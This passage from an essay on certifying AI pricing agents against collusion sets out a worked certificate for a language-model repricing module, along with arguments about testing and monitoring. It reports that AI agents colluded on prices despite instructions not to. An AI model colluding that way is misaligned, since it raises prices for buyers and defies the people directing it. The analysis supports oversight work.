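A second complaint is that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. Riemer and colleagues respond that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult, unstable and hard to verify, and that AI agents remove those obstacles. Breyer gave a different reason for tolerating it, which was that there was no workable remedy. His reason supports their case only if certification turns out to be a workable remedy.

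Defenders of existing law point out that courts already infer coordination from economic evidence and could give more weight to outcomes than to intent. Riemer and colleagues reply that many markets have high prices for innocent reasons, so a court that looked only at outcomes would punish some lawful firms and miss some colluding ones. Testing before deployment is most useful for this problem because the competitive price is known in a test market.

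Finally, some expect technical safeguards, competition between AI vendors, or monitoring after release to be enough, and consider certification premature while models are improving so fast. Supporters of certification reply that agents colluded despite randomness in their choices and instructions not to, that firms have a strong incentive to buy software that raises profits, and that monitoring requires observable violations, which these agents don't leave. The first point relies on a small model that seemed confused by its instructions. The last point is too strong, because Hartline and colleagues' regret audit needs only records of prices and sales, not evidence of intent, and runs for as long as the agent is in use. Tests before release and an audit afterwards would cover different failures.

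### A certificate for a repricing agent

Suppose a shop sells one product with a recorded cost of $10.00 and has one rival. Once an hour, a language model reads reviews, stock levels and the rival's public price, and suggests a price. A short module then posts

max(cost, min(suggestion, rival's price − 0.01, 15.00)).

In other words, the module lowers the suggestion if necessary, so that it undercuts the rival by at least a cent and never exceeds $15.00, but it doesn't go below cost. The certificate could read as follows, for recorded costs between $10.00 and $15.00 and prices in whole cents:

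| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The module with a given fingerprint, together with any language model and any prompt |
| States | 1. No posted price is below the recorded cost or above $15.00. |
| | 2. If the last rival price it read is above the recorded cost, the posted price is at least one cent below that price. |
| | 3. If two shops with the same recorded cost both run the module and read each other's price every hour, both charge that cost within 500 hours. |
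| Assumes | The recorded cost is correct, and the language model can't change it. |
| | The rival's price is read correctly. |
| | Nothing except the module can post a price. |
| | The proof checker and the compiler work. |
| Leaves out | Whether prices are competitive when the rival runs a different program |
| | Whether the owners have an agreement |
| | What data the language model was trained on |
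| | Whether the shop makes a profit |

The first two statements hold against any rival. For the second, the inner "min" is always at least one cent below the rival's price. The final "max" can raise that result, for instance when the language model suggests a price below cost, but only to cost, which is at least one cent below any rival price above cost. For a cost of $10.00 and prices below $100, a computer can also try all 100 million combinations of suggestion and rival price.

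The third statement assumes that the rival runs a copy of the same agent. If both shops start at $15.00 or less, the higher of their two prices is at most 500 cents above cost. It then falls by at least a cent an hour until it reaches cost, which takes up to three weeks. Two copies of the agent therefore cannot sustain collusion, whatever their language models output.

The result can be quite different against another program. If the rival always charges $15.00, the certified shop may always charge $14.99, and buyers pay about 50% more than cost. If the products are identical and everyone buys from the cheaper shop, $14.99 is also the certified shop's best price, so its calibrated regret is zero.

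The assumption about cost is the easiest to abuse. Two owners could meet and agree to record a cost of $14.00 instead of $10.00. All three statements would remain true, and both shops would settle at $14.00. This is a conventional cartel, which an investigator would detect by comparing the recorded cost with the invoices or by finding evidence of the meeting. Even without such an agreement, two shops that license this module would appear to be using a "common pricing algorithm" in California, although it provably drives their prices down to recorded cost.

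The owner gives up flexibility to get these guarantees. Where products differ, the best price is often higher than the rival's. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a seller whose rival charges 1.05 does best by charging about 1.33, but a rule like this one would hold it to 1.04. The owner could ask for a looser rule, but then the second and third statements would have to change too.

The shop can replace its language model or rewrite the prompt without affecting the proof, because the proved statements hold for every suggestion the model could make. A change to the module's formula requires a new check. If someone lets the language model update the recorded cost, the certificate no longer applies, even though the fingerprint stays the same.
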